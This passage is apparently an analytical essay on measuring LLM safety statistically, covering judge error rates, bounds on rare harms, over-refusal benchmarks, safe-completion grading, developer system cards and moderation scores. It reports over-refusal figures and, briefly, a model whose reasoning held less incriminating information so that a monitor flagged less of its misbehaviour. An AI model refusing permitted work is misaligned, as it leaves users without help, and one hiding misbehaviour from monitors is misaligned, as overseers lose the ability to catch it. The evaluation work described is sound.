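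The main weakness is the judge, CalibEval, which Huang and colleagues built themselves and used for both the training targets and the test. On a labelled dataset, it had a sensitivity of 94.4% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers. At those error rates, a beginning with a 1% chance of an unsafe ending would get an expected target of 0.944 × 0.01 + 0.058 × 0.99, or about 6.7%. A guard model that learned to predict 6.7% would look perfectly calibrated in this test, although it overstated the risk almost sevenfold. The low ECE therefore shows that ProbGuard predicts CalibEval's verdicts well. To find out whether it predicts harm, someone would have to label a sample of the endings by hand.

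A separate test used GPT-5 as the judge. With ProbGuard monitoring the first ten tokens, the average success rate of six jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B fell from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. These results suggest that ProbGuard is useful as a filter, but both sets contained only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked every answer would have reduced the success rate to 0%.

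### When no harmful answer turns up

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 answers to a request and none is harmful. The best single estimate of the harm probability is zero, but a small positive value would also fit the data. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* safe answers would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 0.3% for 1,000 answers and about 0.03% for 10,000. Even at 0.03%, there could be up to 300 harmful answers if users sent the request a million times.

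If the 1,000 answers come from 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the bound instead limits the average probability of a harmful answer over all such requests. A few requests could still produce a harmful answer every time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the idea to any number of harmful answers. Its lower end is the probability of a harmful answer that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least the observed count, and its upper end is the probability that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that count. For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. For no harmful answers in n, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval allows only 2.5% error on the upper side, while 3/n allows the full 5%.

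Sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm until the first harmful answer appears. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a positive bound from the model's token probabilities instead. The model assigns every possible answer an exact probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The summed probabilities of any distinct harmful answers can't exceed the total probability of harm. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00003, the total is at least 0.00013, with no sampling error.

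The search treats possible answers as a branching tree and extends the branches that look most promising, based on their probability and the model's internal activations. Choosing a poor branch wastes computing time but can't make the bound wrong. The search also assumes that an answer stays harmful once it has become harmful, so it can count all continuations of a harmful beginning at once. This assumption fits instructions for a weapon better than an answer that states a slur and then explains why it is offensive.

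Nazeri and colleagues tested three small open models, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. For a question about bomb ingredients, their highest lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.2 3B was about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%, so the upper bound was about 80,000 times the lower one. For a similar question to Phi-4, the highest lower bound was 3 in 100 trillion. At a billion such questions a day, that would mean an average of at least one harmful answer every 90 years.

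Each experiment, including all the temperatures and other settings, took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. The sampling intervals are wide partly because 1,000 tokens allow so few answers, about 73 in the Llama example. Sampling more answers would quickly lower the upper end of the intervals, but the lower end would probably stay at zero until many more were sampled.

A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe beyond some level, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound. The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One list included the name of a common network analysis tool, so even a refusal that mentioned the tool would have counted as harmful.

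### Forecasting from a small test

Developers usually want to know about millions of future requests, most of which they haven't seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test. They estimate each request's harm probability, p, take the ten highest and fit a straight line relating a transformed version of p to the logarithm of the number of requests. Every tenfold increase in requests therefore multiplies −log(p) for the most dangerous request by the same factor.

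Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a harm probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a harm probability of 0.001. This tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log(p) by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the harm probability would be about 0.006 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts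 were off by 17 percentage points on average, but they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

Many low-risk requests can add up to a high overall risk. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.0003 probability of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest request.

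Like conformal risk control, these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test requests from past traffic or a small beta test, which is reasonable for ordinary users. Attackers who change their wording after each refusal break the assumption, and Angell and colleagues' tests of reworded requests suggest the error could then be several orders of magnitude.

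## How does probabilistic grading change tests of refusal?

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. Refusal tests therefore need both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Benchmarks usually mark each reply right or wrong, which hides any disagreement among people about whether the model should refuse the request, and among graders about whether the reply is a refusal.

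### Harmless requests that look harmful

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can look harmful. Some use words with two meanings, some are about violence in a video game, and some ask for private details of a fictional character. The unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

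Cui and colleagues automated this work for OR-Bench. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless. The three-model vote then filtered these rewrites. The hard subset contains 1,319 prompts that several leading models refused.

Selecting prompts this way makes the test difficult, but it may also collect labelling mistakes. If 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, as in Cui and colleagues' worked example, the full set of 80,000 contains 1,440 harmful prompts, which is more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. Models probably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so some of the "over-refusals" on the hard subset may be correct refusals.

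*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a human check. One language model wrote a prompt that looked dangerous, a second judged whether it was, and the first revised it until at least one of several other models refused it. Human annotators then kept about 1,100 test prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context, which is a weaker condition than being harmless. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of these prompts. *AOR-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that take audio. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of its harmless requests on average.

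Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of these tests on six models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judges from other companies agreed. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused:

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
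| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models. The table leaves out requests that a provider's filter stopped before the model could finish a reply. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and 16.3% of StrongREJECT's. Counting those blocks as refusals raises its refusal rate to 23.6% on OR-Bench's hard subset and 97.1% on StrongREJECT. It then has the fourth fewest refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset instead of the fewest. The higher figures are the relevant ones for users, who get no answer whether the model refuses or the filter blocks the request.

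### When people disagree about whether to answer

Labelling a request "should refuse" assumes a policy on what models should answer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that GPT-4o answered more requests for adult content advice, and for advice that may need a professional, than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. GPT-4o therefore looks less safe on a refusal score, although OpenAI had deliberately allowed more of these answers.

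A soft label can record such disagreement, here as the share of raters who say that the model should answer the request. If 70% say so, a refusal adds 0.7 to the model's over-refusal score, and a full answer adds 0.3 to its unsafe compliance score. Here are two invented models on ten requests:

| Requests | Share who say "answer" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mostly seen as harmless | 0.9 | Answers 3, refuses 1 | Answers 4 |
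| Four borderline | 0.6 | Answers 4 | Answers 2, refuses 2 |
| Two mostly seen as harmful | 0.1 | Refuses 2 | Refuses 2 |

Under majority labels, the model should answer the first eight requests and refuse the last two. Model A then has one error and model B has two. Soft labels reverse the order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors under majority labels | 1 | 2 |
| Over-refusal under soft labels | 1.1 | 1.4 |
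| Unsafe compliance under soft labels | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Total under soft labels | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The total is the average number of requests on which a randomly chosen rater would object to what the model did. Refusing a request graded 0.9 instead of answering it raises the total by 0.8, while refusing a borderline one raises it by only 0.2. Neither model can reach zero, because some raters will object to any decision. Even a model that followed the majority every time would score 2.2.

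Adding the two scores treats both errors as equally bad. If unsafe compliance is three times as bad as over-refusal, then under the error-weighting rule the model should answer only when more than 75% of raters would. It should therefore refuse all four borderline requests, although most raters would answer them.

### When graders disagree about the reply

Suppose a shop owner asks how people usually shoplift. The model describes no methods but suggests mirrors, cameras and better shelf layouts. Whether this is a refusal depends on the grading rule. OR-Bench's grading prompt, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reuses, has a class for replies that offer alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (shutting down the conversation). Applied to this reply, the written rules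 seem to give:

| Rule | Grade |
|---|---|
| XSTest | Full refusal |
| OR-Bench | Indirect refusal, which counts as a refusal |
| FalseReject | Safe partial compliance |
| *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* | 2 out of 5 |

A benchmark's treatment of partial compliance can change its results considerably. On FalseReject, Llama 3.1 405B fully complied with 56.3% of requests, but its success rate rises to 74.6% if safe partial compliance also counts. For Mistral 7B, the same change raises the figure from 82.1% to 99.5%, so almost all of its apparent refusals were partial answers.

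Rules for grading replies to harmful requests differ too. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an on-topic answer as a refusal if it leaves out the actionable details. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts partial compliance as compliance. But if the model says it cannot help and then gives general principles, the reply counts only if those principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

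With a clear rule, graders can agree very closely. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators sorted 100 replies into full, partial and no compliance, and agreed on all of them. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), judges from three model families, each run twice, decided only whether a reply was an explicit refusal, and they were unanimous on 98% of 250 replies. This supports using categories for the wording of a reply, but it doesn't settle whether explicit refusals are the right thing to count.

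Agreement is lower in other studies. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared a judge's labels with those of native speakers. Cohen's kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 for most Indic languages but only 0.56 for Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of judges disagreed with the human majority on 5 of 50 replies, and the three annotators had split two to one on all five. Reporting the share of annotators who chose each label would have shown that these replies were uncertain.

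Searching for refusal phrases overcounts refusals for some models and undercounts them for others. Over all 7,664 of Jordan's prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase search but 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the rate was 7.0% by phrase search and 11.5% according to the judges.

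An evaluator can combine doubt about whether a request should be answered with doubt about whether the reply is a refusal. If 70% of raters would answer a request and 40% of graders call the reply a refusal, the reply adds 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to over-refusal and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to unsafe compliance. The 0.4 has to reflect doubt about whether the reply is a refusal. If everyone agrees that the reply is a partial answer, it needs its own category or a helpfulness score, because a 40% probability of refusal would misdescribe it.

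### A curve instead of two numbers

A model's over-refusal and unsafe compliance scores describe it at one level of caution. For the ten invented requests, these are the best scores available at several levels:

| Requests refused | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8 |
| The two mostly seen as harmful | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Those two and one borderline | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Those two and two borderline (model B) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
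| Those two and all four borderline | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| All ten | 6.2 | 0 |

On a graph, these points form a curve that never reaches zero on both axes at once. Model B is on the curve, but model A, at 1.1 and 1.9, is off it because refusing one borderline request instead of a harmless one would improve both of its scores. The curve therefore separates poor judgment, as in model A, from a choice of how cautious to be.

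*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has data for a real curve. The study pushed a Gemma model towards refusing by adding a vector to its internal activations, at several strengths. With a vector derived from WildGuard's data, the model refused 95%, 97% and 100% of harmful prompts at three strengths, and 25%, 59% and 99% of harmless ones. A developer who saw only the middle pair, 97% and 59%, wouldn't know that a gentler setting refuses almost as many harmful prompts and less than half as many harmless ones. (Half of the harmless prompts were in the test because they had drawn refusals before, so these rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use.)

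Outsiders can change a commercial model's instructions, though not its activations. When Cui and colleagues told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. Across the 32 models they tested, the rank correlation between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 0.89. Much of the difference between models was therefore in how cautious they were.

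Another way to draw a curve is to give each request a refusal probability and vary the threshold above which it counts as refused. This probability can be estimated by repeating the request and counting refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the model's probabilities for a fixed list of refusal openings. This takes less compute, but it misses refusals with other wording, and the list includes "No,", which can also begin an ordinary answer.

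### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a way of training models that shifts attention from the request to the answer. Its older o3 model gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework composition when the question read like an engineering problem. It refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives this reward:

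reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation gets no credit, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. A refusal that gives reasons and offers useful alternatives can get more. The safety score falls as a violation becomes clearer or more severe, so it isn't a probability of harm.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (open to both legitimate and harmful purposes) or malicious. It marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

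Those two models differ in many ways, so a second comparison, between models that differed only in their safety training, is better evidence for the method. People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

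Grading the answer, rather than only checking for refusal, lets a response that offers a safe alternative to a harmful request earn credit for helpfulness. But a harm grade alone misses over-refusal, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, so evaluators need the helpfulness score to detect it.

OpenAI averages helpfulness over only the safe answers, which can also mislead. Suppose two models each give full, safe answers to three requests, and each answer is rated 4. On a fourth request, one model gives an unsafe answer and the other gives a safe warning rated 2. The first model averages 4.0, because the average excludes its unsafe answer, and the second averages 3.5.

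*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every unsafe answer a score of 0 and rescaling helpfulness to run from 0 to 1. The two models would then average 0.75 and 0.83. The benchmark has 115 tasks, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions that differ only in apparent intent. The best of 20 models, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, though malicious requests leave little room for safe help.

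Their results also suggest that a vague answer shouldn't be treated as half safe. On dual-use prompts, 58% of high-level answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct ones. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19% of the answers were unsafe. Models may give high-level answers to the riskiest requests, so the comparison doesn't show that vagueness itself adds risk.

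When dual-use prompts were each worded in five ways, 25% of them drew both safe and unsafe answers, which a single verdict per request would hide. The grader was also least reliable on dual-use prompts. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78, compared with about 0.2 for benign and malicious prompts. Grading the answer therefore shifts much of the uncertainty from whether the request is harmful to whether the answer is.

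### Separating clear requests from borderline ones

A critic could object that soft labels excuse plain mistakes. If 5% of raters carelessly say that a model shouldn't explain how to gut a fish, a model that refuses gets a little credit and one that answers gets a small penalty. In a large test, unavoidable error from borderline requests can also hide a few absurd refusals. In the invented example, even the best model loses 2.2 points, 1.6 of them on the four borderline requests.

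The objection holds for clear cases, and the remedy is to report them separately with ordinary verdicts. Model A then has one error on the six clear requests, and model B has none. On the four borderline requests, A's average soft error is 0.40 and B's is 0.50. A developer can see that A made the only plain mistake and that B was more cautious than most raters wanted.

Some datasets already group requests by how harmful they are. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests into five levels of harm, with 100 of them borderline. For PHTest, another over-refusal benchmark, Jordan reports that Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the harmless prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones. Pooling the two groups would give a refusal rate of about 11%, which describes neither group well.

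Evaluators need to assign requests to these groups before they see any model's replies. Otherwise a developer could call a request borderline because its own model got it wrong.

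## What do developers, benchmarks and platforms report today?

Anthropic and OpenAI still report the safety of a new model mainly as the share of its responses that a grader judges safe or unsafe. Both add margins of error to some of these rates, but neither publishes the grader's error rates alongside them. Most moderation services go further and return a score, but only some describe it as a probability.

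### Two system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both date from September. The figures below are for these models, although the companies described newer versions in November, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

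| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety rate | Share of answers that don't facilitate the requested harm | Share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow |
| Test prompts | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Hard cases based on real conversations |
| Error bars | ± on most rates, with no explanation beside them | 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreaks |
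| Grader | Not named beside the rates | Not named beside the rates |
| Grader's sensitivity, specificity or calibration | Not given beside the rates | Not given beside the rates |

OpenAI's evaluations hub, which covers earlier models, describes the grader in general terms as an "autograder", a tool that scores answers automatically.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported changes from the previous model instead of absolute rates. Readers could see whether the new model did better, but not how often either model failed.

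### What Anthropic's margins cover

Anthropic tests the model both through its programming interface (the API), without a system prompt, and on its consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions:

| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, consumer site | Harmless requests refused, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) |

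The system prompt reduces Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a larger difference than there is between any two models in Anthropic's comparison. The tests leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so neither figure is the failure rate users encounter.

The refusal rates depend just as much on the choice of prompts. Opus 5 refused almost none of Anthropic's harmless requests but far more of the hard ones in Jordan's tests.

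Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 1.67 points on harmful requests, more than the stated margins can explain. Most of the difference comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose and then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use.

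Someone who considers safer-injection advice useful would call some of these flags false alarms. Suppose 3% of both models' answers are truly harmful and the grader catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.7% of Opus 5's harmless answers and 2.4% of Fable 5.1's, the reported failure rates are 3.7% and 5.3%, almost exactly the published ones. The two models would be equally safe, and testing more prompts would not reveal it.

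The margins of error are hard to interpret. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (± 14 points) through the API and 94% of the time (± 7) on the consumer site. Both margins are consistent with an ordinary 95% interval for 45 to 50 independent conversations.

The same formula doesn't fit the harmful-request rates. A margin of 0.08 points around 99.53% implies about 28,000 answers. With that many answers, the margin around the API test's 94.67% would be 0.26 points, but Anthropic gives 0.73. The API test may have used fewer answers, or its margin may account for something else. Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 5 system card for its general method.

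Some margins of error also fail near 0% and 100%. Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child-safety requests is 99.90% (± 0.15), so the interval extends above 100%. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no margin, although even 3,000 requests without a refusal would be compatible with a true refusal rate of about 0.1%.

Anthropic's new test of influence operations uses ten conversations generated from each of 16 scenarios. A correlation of 0.5 between conversations from the same scenario would more than double the margin of error, as it would for ten jailbreak wrappers around one request.

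This test also replaced an older one, and its new criteria count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful. Each risk area has its own grading rules, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

### Why OpenAI's rates don't describe ordinary traffic

OpenAI built its main safety test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it says the resulting error rates don't represent average use. Its fixed jailbreak test has a similar bias, because attacking models generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

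Choosing prompts this way helps developers find remaining weaknesses, but it can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all requests, independently of each other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, even though they are equally safe overall. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects its older models to score lower on the jailbreak test. Half of those prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data, which is a good way to check whether the training generalizes but doesn't remove the bias against older models.

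The same caution applies to the cyber figures. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those attacks, but readers cannot convert it into a rate for ordinary users or compare it with Anthropic's 94.67%, which comes from different prompts, a different grader and a different definition of success.

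OpenAI reports repeated attempts in its multi-turn jailbreak test. A model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than an average over single attempts does. The results for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) are averages per query. They rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra. At Astra's rate, if every query carried the same independent risk, an attacker with 100 queries would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

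A fall in flags can also come from a change in the monitor's sensitivity. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, flags would fall by a quarter even if behaviour had not changed. The rest of the drop, roughly another quarter of Sol's flags, would still be evidence of a real improvement.

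OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older cards. After publication, it corrected Astra's health results because a test was misconfigured, and added results for updated versions of some alignment tests.

### Risk levels in words

Developers publish qualitative judgements rather than rates for the most serious risks. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Nobody can check whether "low" is well calibrated without knowing if it means one in a hundred or one in a million.

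A measured score doesn't help much if the threshold is unclear. In biological tests of Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that readers don't know what result would have crossed that threshold.

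One advantage of reporting results in words is that an evaluator can decline to give a verdict when a forced pass or fail would be less informative. For example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

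### From a violation rate to a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns the share of bad answers into a grade. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard. Several evaluator models work together to decide whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. The grade then depends mostly on a comparison with a reference system based on small, openly available models:

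| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

A relative grade protects against one kind of evaluator error. If the evaluator misses half of each system's violations and raises no false alarms, both measured rates fall by half and their ratio stays the same.

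False alarms don't cancel in this way. Suppose 2% of the reference system's answers and 0.5% of the tested system's are true violations, a ratio of 0.25, which is graded "Very Good". An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 3.8% and 2.4% of the answers, respectively. The ratio would rise to 0.65, and without a correction the grade would fall to "Good". Even a system with no violations would miss the top grade if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of its answers.

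A company choosing a chatbot will probably find five grades easier to use than a rate with an interval. But systems at 0.49 and 0.51 times the reference rate get different grades even if the difference is due to chance, so the rate and its interval should appear beside the grade.

### What moderation services mean by a score

Moderation services offer more than a verdict, but their scales measure different things. Their documentation describes the outputs as follows:

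| Service | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0 to 1 | Probability that a reader would see the comment as toxic |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0 to 1 for each category, plus a verdict | Confidence that the content breaks OpenAI's policy |
| Google's Gemini API | Negligible, low, medium or high | Probability that the content is unsafe |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0 to 7, or only 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Severity |

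Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has the clearest definition, because researchers can check it with a survey.

OpenAI used to tell developers not to interpret its moderation scores as probabilities. When it introduced a new moderation model in September 2024, it said that the scores now represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately. Customers still have to check how well calibrated the scores are on their own content. OpenAI warns that custom rules based on the scores may need recalibration when it updates the model.

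Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe. The standard Gemini API filters by probability, while Google's cloud platform also returns severity scores and lets customers use them in blocking decisions. Azure returns severity without a probability, so a customer can't tell a clear case at level 4 from a doubtful one.

### When the scorer changes

Researchers have often used Perspective to report how toxic a language model's output is. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's models from time to time, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took the outputs of the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford, and rescored the same outputs with a newer version of Perspective. The models' toxicity ranking changed.

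A threshold can make a small change in scores look large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs score above 0.5, and 60 of those score 0.52. If an update to the scorer lowers those 60 scores to 0.48, the reported toxicity rate falls from 10% to 4%, while the average score falls by only 0.0024. A researcher who compared an old model's published rate with a new model's rate measured after the update could mistake this drop for a safety improvement.

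Rescoring every output with the same version solves the problem while that version is available, but Jigsaw has announced that Perspective will end after 2026. To keep using old results after that, researchers will need the original outputs and a human-labelled sample to connect those results to a new scorer.

### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure than developers provide voluntarily. Article 15 requires online services, except those run by small firms, to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal the kind of miscalibration that Du and colleagues found outside English.

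The Act itself doesn't define the error rate, though, and the choice of definition matters enormously. Suppose a platform screens a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. The filter removes 8,000 of those and 2,000 harmless ones:

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all posts | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Wrong removals among removed posts | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
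| Violations missed | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Removals reversed, if a tenth of wrongly affected users appeal successfully | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |

A platform could use the first or the last figure to make a mediocre filter look excellent. Appeals are especially weak evidence because they leave out missed violations and people who don't appeal. Sensitivity and specificity, measured on a random sample of posts, would be much more useful.

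Guidance on testing AI models is less binding. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends measures of uncertainty alongside performance results, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy for a judge. The UK AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for analyzing evaluation results with multilevel models. It can account for related test items, such as conversations from the same scenario.

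### What a reader can work out

Readers can calculate the uncertainty in a result if a report gives counts, but not if it gives only a percentage. Anthropic reports a test in which an outside company's automated attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. If the queries were a random sample, the 95% interval for the dual-use success rate would run from about 0.2% to 7%, and the rate for harmful queries could be as high as about 3%.

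Readers can't correct for a grader's errors using counts alone. Fable 5.1's reported failure rate is 5.33%, with a published margin of 0.73 points. If the grader's sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.95, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6.7%, a much wider range than the published margin implies.

A low reported rate limits how many answers the grader can have wrongly flagged. On the consumer site, it flagged 0.47% of the answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. The main unknown is how many harmful answers it missed. If it caught all of them, the true failure rate is at most 0.47%, and if it caught half, the rate could be up to 0.94%. For rates this low, the most useful number a developer could add is the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it catches.
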